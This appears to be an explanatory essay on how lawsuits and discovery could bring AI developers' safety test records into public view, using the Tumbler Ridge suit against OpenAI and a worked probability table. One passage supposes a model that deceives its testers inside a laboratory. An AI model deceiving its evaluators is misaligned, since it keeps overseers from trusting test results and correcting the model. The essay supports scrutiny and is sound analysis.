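Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by building a weapon. They become relevant when somebody uses a model that way. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing the company in California. The plaintiffs could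 reasonably ask what OpenAI's own tests had found about violent requests.

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed. OpenAI had argued for sealing them, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a U.S. law on electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because news coverage had already revealed many of the conversations. *Mother Jones* had published some of them that fall, and this leak made it harder to keep the official record sealed.

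Corley ordered the release for December 8 but held back the conversations about explosives and other weapons. This exception is sensible, and it would probably apply even more strongly to a report on how a model could help someone make a pathogen. The public might learn that such a test took place and that the company launched the model anyway, but not much about what the model could do.

A model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory has usually injured nobody. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. Most plaintiffs would also be unable to get information about these systems. A safety researcher who lost a job after reporting the deception could sue for retaliation, and the report would be relevant to that case, but many employment disputes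 go to private arbitration. If the company later released a related model that hurt someone, the victim could argue that the earlier tests were a warning.

This problem is worse for estimates of catastrophic risk. A company might privately put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent, but a person can't ordinarily collect damages for a disaster that hasn't happened. The estimate could still matter if the company had told the public something different. It would be relevant if a state made a claim about catastrophic risk like the existing claims over OpenAI's safety promises.

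U.S. securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and these companies can be liable for misleading statements. If a company described a danger as hypothetical after its own tests had found it, shareholders who lost money could sue and ask for the tests.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched reports of AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. Of 1,901 incidents, half involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies omit these harms because they fall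 on everyone, so no single person can hold a company to account. This explanation is less certain than the pattern itself, but the same reasoning applies to lawsuits, since there is no discovery about a harm if no plaintiff can sue over it.

### The odds for one document

Suppose a company has a test report showing that its chatbot often encourages self-harm, and an injured user sues. The suit makes the report public only if five things happen. The chances below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier things have happened.

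| Step | Chance | Running total | Final total if this chance were 0.8 | Change that could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suit survives dismissal | 0.6 | 60% | 4.0% | A law giving developers a clear duty of care |
| The parties don't settle before production | 0.5 | 30% | 4.8% | An earlier start to discovery, or coordinated suits |
| The plaintiff requests the report and gets it | 0.5 | 15% | 4.8% | Required record-keeping and a clearer test for access |
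| A lawyer files it in court | 0.4 | 6% | 6.0% | A return to routine filing of discovery |
| The court leaves it unsealed or unseals it | 0.5 | 3% | 4.8% | A stricter national sealing standard |

The final chance that the report becomes public is 3 percent, although no single step is very unlikely. Raising the probability of any one of the five steps to 80 percent would at most double that chance. Raising all five to 80 percent would bring it to about 33 percent, so even a broad set of reforms would leave the report private about two-thirds of the time.

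Some of these chances may be too high. If the company always asked for sealing and succeeded at the rate Engstrom and colleagues found, at least 90 percent, the last chance would be at most 0.1 and the total at most 0.6 percent. But judges sometimes refuse, as Corley's order shows, especially when the subject has already attracted attention. The calculation also covers only one document. A suit that reaches the last two steps will usually make some other document public, so the chance of learning something is higher than 3 percent.

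A reform can also remove steps. If every suit that reached production ended with a public archive like Minnesota's tobacco depository, the public would have a 15 percent chance of seeing the report, because nobody would have to file or unseal it. An exception allowing lawyers to share safety documents with a regulator would give the regulator a chance of up to 15 percent.

If ten companies each had such a report, and each faced one unrelated suit with a 3 percent chance of making it public, the chance that at least one report became public would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

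Ten linked suits against one company would reveal less than that. If one judge rules on dismissal for all ten, and the plaintiffs share one production and one set of exhibits, the company would have to settle every suit to avoid production. That would happen less than one time in a thousand if each suit settled independently. Settlement would therefore almost never prevent production, but the other four steps would still succeed or fail for all ten suits together. The total probability is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 percent.

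That is twice the chance from a single suit and less than a quarter of the chance from ten separate ones. The estimate is probably too low, because ten plaintiffs together can pay for better lawyers and more experts. If that help raised the chance of obtaining the report to 0.8 and the chance of filing it to 0.7, the overall chance would be about 17 percent.

### Barriers to evidence

The third step may be the hardest to improve, because a plaintiff often needs evidence to justify a request for evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call this a "Catch-22" in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. The company objects that the plaintiff hasn't shown why access is necessary, which the plaintiff can't do without access. Even a plaintiff with a good reason may have to overcome objections about trade secrets, users' privacy or cost.

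In 24 proceedings, parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a California case, the court thought published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough without the source code. In New Jersey, an appeals court allowed access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it.

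The New Jersey defendant had unusual help from an audit of FST, a program based on a method similar to TrueAllele's. A court in earlier litigation had ordered disclosure of FST's code, and the audit found that the program left out some weak evidence. This choice wasn't apparent from FST's documentation and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defendant could cite the flaw as a reason to examine TrueAllele, an argument that would have been much weaker without the earlier order.

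These cases are a poor guide to the exact odds in an injury suit. The best known are criminal cases, where different discovery rules apply, and they concern source code, which companies guard more closely than ordinary emails. A family may need only the emails, but some AI safety questions require access to the system. If a company has withdrawn the version of a chatbot that a teenager used, its current model may not reproduce the fault, and the old test reports may be all that remains.

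Cen and colleagues propose a test of relevance, proportionality and necessity that judges could use in such disputes. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A plaintiff who can't inspect a model's internal workings might learn as much by running many queries on it, if given enough computing power and the relevant user logs. This would make it harder for a company to defeat a request just by showing that one item is secret. But the plaintiff would still need experts to design the queries and interpret the results.

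Plaintiffs also have to know what to look for. *The Knowledge Remedy* recounts a suit against DuPont in which a farmer knew that his animals drank from a foaming creek beside a landfill. It took his lawyer many months of discovery to learn of C8, the chemical at the center of the case, partly because DuPont delayed. Similarly, a family harmed by a chatbot may have read the whole conversation without knowing that an internal test had predicted it.

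### Discovery as a form of regulation

Some legal scholars think such suits are worthwhile because they do part of a regulator's job. *When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) argues that injury suits are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal what they know about the risks. An agency can't act on a danger it hasn't heard about, which weakens the usual objection that an expert agency can regulate better than a jury.

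In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) compares discovery with the power of federal agencies to demand company records. He argues that private plaintiffs need similar investigative tools because Congress has left them much of the enforcement of employment, antitrust and environmental law. He therefore thinks a judge deciding whether a request is proportional should consider its benefits to the whole industry and the cost of a comparable agency investigation, as well as the amount the plaintiff could win.

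One of his examples is a suit by Disney shareholders over a $140 million payment to a departing executive. Discovery and the trial generated more than 9,000 pages of transcripts, and Disney won. For the parties, much of that effort was wasted. But Disney and several other companies changed how their boards worked, and the case informed later federal rules on executive pay.

Zambrano limits his main argument to statutes that Congress deliberately left to private enforcement. Injury claims mostly rest on state common law, and he leaves open whether the comparison with agencies holds for them, so the strongest version of his theory does not cover most of the chatbot suits. A law that set safety duties for AI developers and let private people enforce them would fit the theory much better, and would make more safety records relevant.

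Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider product liability suits often unwarranted, especially for products where regulation and market forces are already fairly strong. They estimate that moving a dollar to an accident victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. Their objection may apply less to AI products, because customers can't easily avoid a dangerous one if the evidence of danger is in the developer's files. But their cost estimate is a good reason not to treat litigation as a cheap substitute for required disclosure.

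Kierans and colleagues want liability and disclosure to support each other. They argue that voluntary safety standards can already carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners were liable for not carrying a working radio even though most tugs didn't have one. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't defend skipping a test just by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

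This would help plaintiffs survive dismissal and make test records more relevant. It would not by itself produce a plaintiff who could seek the last two kinds of information in the earlier table. For those, the proposal's documentation requirement is more useful, because developers would have to keep the records whether or not anyone had been hurt.

### What companies write down

Discovery can change a company's behavior even if the public never sees the documents. Zambrano repeats a story from a New York lawyer who was defending a manufacturer in a product suit. While preparing the case, the lawyer learned enough to tell the chief executive that the company's safety and quality controls "were a mess." A settlement the next day would have kept the evidence private, but the executive would still have known about the problems.

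Fear of discovery can also make a company careful about what it records. Suppose opposing lawyers have a 15 percent chance of reading a safety memo, as in the table, and the memo would add $100 million to what the company pays if they read it. Writing the memo then has an expected cost of $15 million. The company could spend some of that money on removing the danger. It could also tell its engineers to discuss safety problems by phone, or never run the test that the memo would report.

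In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) finds a similar incentive in environmental law, which often doesn't require companies to study the harm they may cause and can impose more regulation on those that do. Zambrano accepts that discovery may deter useful conduct. For example, managers may avoid writing down a lawful comparison of a safety measure's cost with the lives it would save, because the calculation would look terrible in a newspaper. He thinks protective orders and sealing already deal with this problem. Those measures address publication, but a sealed memo can still raise the price of a settlement.

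Keeping quiet also has drawbacks for the company. Engineers who can't write down a problem will have trouble getting colleagues to fix it, and a jury may think worse of a company that never tested than of one that tested and acted on the results. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear operators suggesting that good records of how managers handled risks can reduce liability. They also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A rule requiring tests and records would make it harder for companies to overlook problems in this way.

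But required records can become formulaic. Allmendinger and colleagues found that nearly half of the valid matches between incidents and earlier disclosures depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An engineer or a plaintiff can learn almost nothing from such a sentence, though it may protect the company from investors.

Nobody has measured how many safety memos the fear of lawsuits prevents, or how many dangers it leads companies to fix. Both effects should be weaker if a company expects to settle early. If the chance that a case doesn't settle before production fell from 0.5 to 0.1, opposing lawyers would read the memo only 3 percent of the time, and its expected cost would fall from $15 million to $3 million. The company would then have less reason either to keep the danger out of its own files or to fix it.
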